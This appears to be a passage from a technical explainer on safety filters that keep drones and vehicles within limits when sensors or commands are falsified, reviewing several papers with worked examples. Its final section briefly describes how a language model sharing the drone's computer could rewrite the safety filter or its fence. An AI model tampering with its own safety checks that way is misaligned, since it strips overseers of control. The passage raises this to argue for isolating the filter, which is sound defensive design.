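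Tan and colleagues assume a limit on the number of falsified sensors instead of on the size of the error. The attacker may know the drone's state, its model and the design of the filter, and may replace readings with any values, but can falsify at most s of the p sensors and cannot change which ones.

1. It stores the recent sensor readings and the commands that the drone carried out.
2. It goes through every possible group of p − s sensors. At least one group contains only intact sensors.
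3. For each group, it looks for a motion that obeys the drone's model and matches all the group's readings to within the known noise. If there is none, the group must contain a false sensor, and the filter discards it.
4. It uses the stored commands to carry each remaining solution forward to the present. The results are the plausible states, and the true state is always among them.
5. It picks the command closest to the nominal one that satisfies the barrier condition for every plausible state.

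The first four steps are called secure state reconstruction. The last step makes the command safe for the true state even if the filter cannot identify that state.

### Why three sensors are enough and two are not

Suppose three sensors measure a drone's height without noise, and at most one of them gives a false reading. They read 10, 10 and 14 m. At least two readings must be correct, and only the two 10 m readings agree, so the height must be 10 m. With only two sensors, reading 10 and 14 m, either could be the false one, so both heights are plausible.

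The filter therefore needs at least 2s + 1 identical sensors to find the true value when s of them give false readings. Most machines have sensors that measure different things, so control theorists use a more general condition. A system is observable if a long enough record of its sensor readings determines its state. For example, a moving object is observable with only a position sensor, because successive positions determine its speed, but not with only a speed sensor, which doesn't measure where the object started. A system is r-sparse observable if it remains observable no matter which r sensors are removed.

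*Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes the plausible states exactly for linear systems without noise. If the system is 2s-sparse observable, meaning that any p − 2s sensors are enough to determine the state, the true state is the only plausible one. Any two plausible states each match at least p − s sensors, so at least p − 2s sensors match both, and the two states must be the same. If the system is only s-sparse observable, there may be several plausible states, but their number is finite. If it is not even s-sparse observable, an attacker can make infinitely many states plausible.

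The simulated vehicle had eight sensors, two each for its position and velocity in two directions. Three sensors gave false readings, so three of the four pairs disagreed. Choosing one reading from each of those pairs gives eight combinations. But in one direction both the position and the velocity were in dispute, and only matching choices obeyed the equations of motion, which left four plausible states. The filter could not identify the true one, but it kept the vehicle within its limits.

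Noise makes the comparison less precise. If each intact height sensor can be wrong by up to 0.5 m, readings of 10.0, 10.6 and 11.4 m leave two possible height ranges. The first two readings fit a height between 10.1 and 10.5 m, and the last two fit one between 10.9 and 11.1 m. The drone filter uses a simpler but wider bound. It takes the value that best fits a group of readings and sets the margin of error to the noise limit plus the largest mismatch. For the first pair, this gives 10.3 ± 0.8 m, compared with the exact range of 10.3 ± 0.2 m.

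### One command for every plausible state

Consider a drone that flies along a line between boundaries at −3 and 3 m and takes a velocity u as its command. With a gain of 1 per second, the barrier conditions at position x are

−(3 + x) ≤ u ≤ 3 − x.

If the drone's plausible positions are 1 m and 2.5 m, the command must lie between −4 and 0.5 m/s. If the drone is actually at 1 m, it can only get as far as 1.5 m, because by then the other plausible position has reached the boundary.

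Sometimes no command satisfies all the conditions. For example, if the plausible positions are −4 and 4 m, the first requires a velocity of at least 1 m/s and the second requires at most −1 m/s. The drone filter's theorem therefore holds only if a suitable command always exists, which Tan and colleagues say is hard to verify in advance. When none exists, their drone receives a zero-velocity command. This fallback is reasonable inside a fenced area, but the theorem does not cover it.

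### The simulation and the flights

The filter uses a linear model in which the drone moves in a horizontal plane and its velocity approaches the commanded velocity after a short lag. A standard autopilot handles the tilting and the rotors. The filter receives eight values, two copies each of the position and velocity in both directions, and assumes that at most one is false. The system is 1-sparse observable, meaning that its state can still be determined after any one value is removed. It is not 2-sparse observable, because the velocity readings cannot determine a position if both of its copies are removed. The filter therefore cannot always identify which copy is false.

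The drone flew repeatedly around a square just inside a boundary. In simulation, the boundary was 6 m from the centre in each direction and the corners of the route were 30 cm inside it. In the real flights, these distances were 3 m and 20 cm. An ordinary barrier filter was active from the start. The researchers then falsified one position value in four different ways and later turned on the secure filter.

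With the ordinary filter, the drone crossed the boundary in two of the four simulated tests and three of the four flights. The secure filter brought it back inside each time, and it continued on its route. In one flight, the false position was consistent with the drone's motion, so the filter had to allow for both positions. As a result, the drone stayed farther than necessary from one side of the boundary.

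These tests are encouraging but limited. The drone carried two complete sets of sensors, but in the flights the second set of values was an exact copy of the first, so the two differed only in the falsified value. Readings from two real sets would drift apart, and the filter would have to distinguish this drift from an attack.

### What sampling adds

*Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to nonlinear systems. Like other sampled filters, it uses a small margin to keep h from becoming negative between updates.

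Another margin covers the numerical error in predicting the next state. With fourth-order Runge–Kutta, a standard method, the bound on this error is proportional to the fifth power of the time step, so halving the step divides the bound by 32.

The filter also needs a window of past readings to work out quantities such as speed, and any uncertainty at the start of the window can grow by the end. In the paper's simulation, a wheeled vehicle moves at up to 5 m/s and the window is a quarter of a second long. If the heading is uncertain by 0.1 radians at the start, the position is uncertain by up to another 12.5 cm at the end. Because of this uncertainty, the plausible states no longer coincide, even with 2s-sparse observability. If each intact group determines the state to within a distance δ, the plausible states can lie up to 4δ from the true one.

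The vehicle had to stay within 3 m of a line. Two of its five sensors gave false readings, and a remote controller received only those two. Without the secure filter, the vehicle went outside the 3 m limit while the controller's data showed it following its intended path. With the filter, which ran on board and received all five readings, the vehicle stayed within the limit.

Any three of these sensors are enough to determine the vehicle's state while it moves, but not when it stands still or drives exactly parallel to one of the axes. Stopping, the usual emergency action, would therefore leave the filter without information it needs.

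### The computing cost

If s of the p sensors may be false, the number of groups to check is p!/(s!(p − s)!). That is 8 for the drone and 10 for the wheeled vehicle, but 462 when 5 of 11 sensors may be false, and almost 850 million when 10 of 40 may be. Secure state reconstruction is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

*Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster filter. It splits the system's motion into independent parts, called modes, instead of reconstructing whole states. For each mode, it collects the values that enough sensors support. It then adds up the worst value from each mode without checking whether those values can occur together. This makes the safety condition at least as strict as the exact one, so the filter still keeps the command safe but may change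 it more than necessary.

In a simulation with 11 sensors, 5 of which gave false readings, both the exact filter and the faster one kept an unstable system within its limits. The faster one changed the commands more. Its theory assumes sensors without noise, which rules out direct use on a real drone.

### When a neural network does the seeing

Comparing sensors does not help if a machine has only one camera. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) instead assumes a limit on how much an attacker can change each number in the image. A verification program, using the same kind of linear bounds as the barrier checks described earlier, calculates every state the neural network could report for any image within that limit. The filter adds the network's known error and tests each command against all the resulting states.

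In simulation, an aircraft taxied at 5 m/s and had to stay within 10 m of the runway's centreline. Under attack, it stayed on the runway only with the filter. The calculation took 0.032 seconds of each 0.1-second step.

For part of the run, the set of possible states extended beyond the safe set, so no command was safe for all of them. The filter steered as far right as it could, which moved every possible position in the safe direction. Rober and colleagues prove that this keeps the true state safe as long as one direction is safe for all the dangerous states in the set. If the set reached both edges of the runway, there would be no such direction.

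The proof also requires the attack to stay within the assumed strength.

### False commands are easier to contain

If an attacker alters the commands but not the sensors, an ordinary barrier filter placed after the attacked link is enough, because its proof holds for every nominal command.

Some protection is possible even without sensors. In *Enforcing Safety under Actuator Attacks through Input Filtering*, Escudero, Murguia and colleagues (2021) design filters that change commands just before they reach the actuators, so that no sequence of commands can drive the system into a dangerous state. They assume that the commands are limited in size and that the system returns to rest when the commands stop.

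For example, if ẋ = −x + u and u is at most 2 in size, x eventually stays within 2 of zero. A filter that halves every command keeps x within 1 of zero. But this filter doesn't use x, so it also halves harmless commands. Escudero and colleagues' filters can treat slow and fast changes in the command differently, which makes them less restrictive than a fixed limit.

The paper's numerical example does not show that the filter was needed. Each actuator follows ẋ = −150x + 100u, with u at most 2 and a safety limit of about 8. Starting from rest, x cannot exceed 100 × 2/150 = 1.33, even with no filter. The calculation indicated a danger because it used a loose upper bound on the reachable states.

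A filter without sensors also cannot keep a drone inside a fence. Even a small constant velocity command will eventually carry the drone past any boundary, so the filter needs the drone's position.

### Where the filter has to sit

No component between the filter and the actuators should be able to change a command. If an attacker could alter commands after the filter, the drone would no longer carry out the safe ones. The secure filter's stored commands would also differ from those the drone carried out, so it could discard the group of intact sensors.

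The sensor readings need their own protected path to the filter. If they pass through software that an attacker controls, the attacker can falsify all of them at once, and the limit s no longer holds. An engineer therefore has to count independent paths rather than sensors. The drone's two sets of sensors each connect to a separate flight controller, so an attacker who took over one controller could falsify four of the eight values, although the filter allows for only one. As with the two height sensors, a third controller would be needed to tell which of the two was false.

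In the flights, the drone's mission computer ran the nominal controller, the secure filter and the program that falsified the readings. Sharing one computer was convenient for an experiment but would be a poor arrangement for a drone that takes commands from a language model. If the model's software could change other programs on that computer, it could change the filter, the fence or the assumed number of false sensors.

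A safer design would run the filter on a separate processor connected directly to the sensors and actuators. The language model could still read the sensor data, but its software could send the filter only nominal commands.
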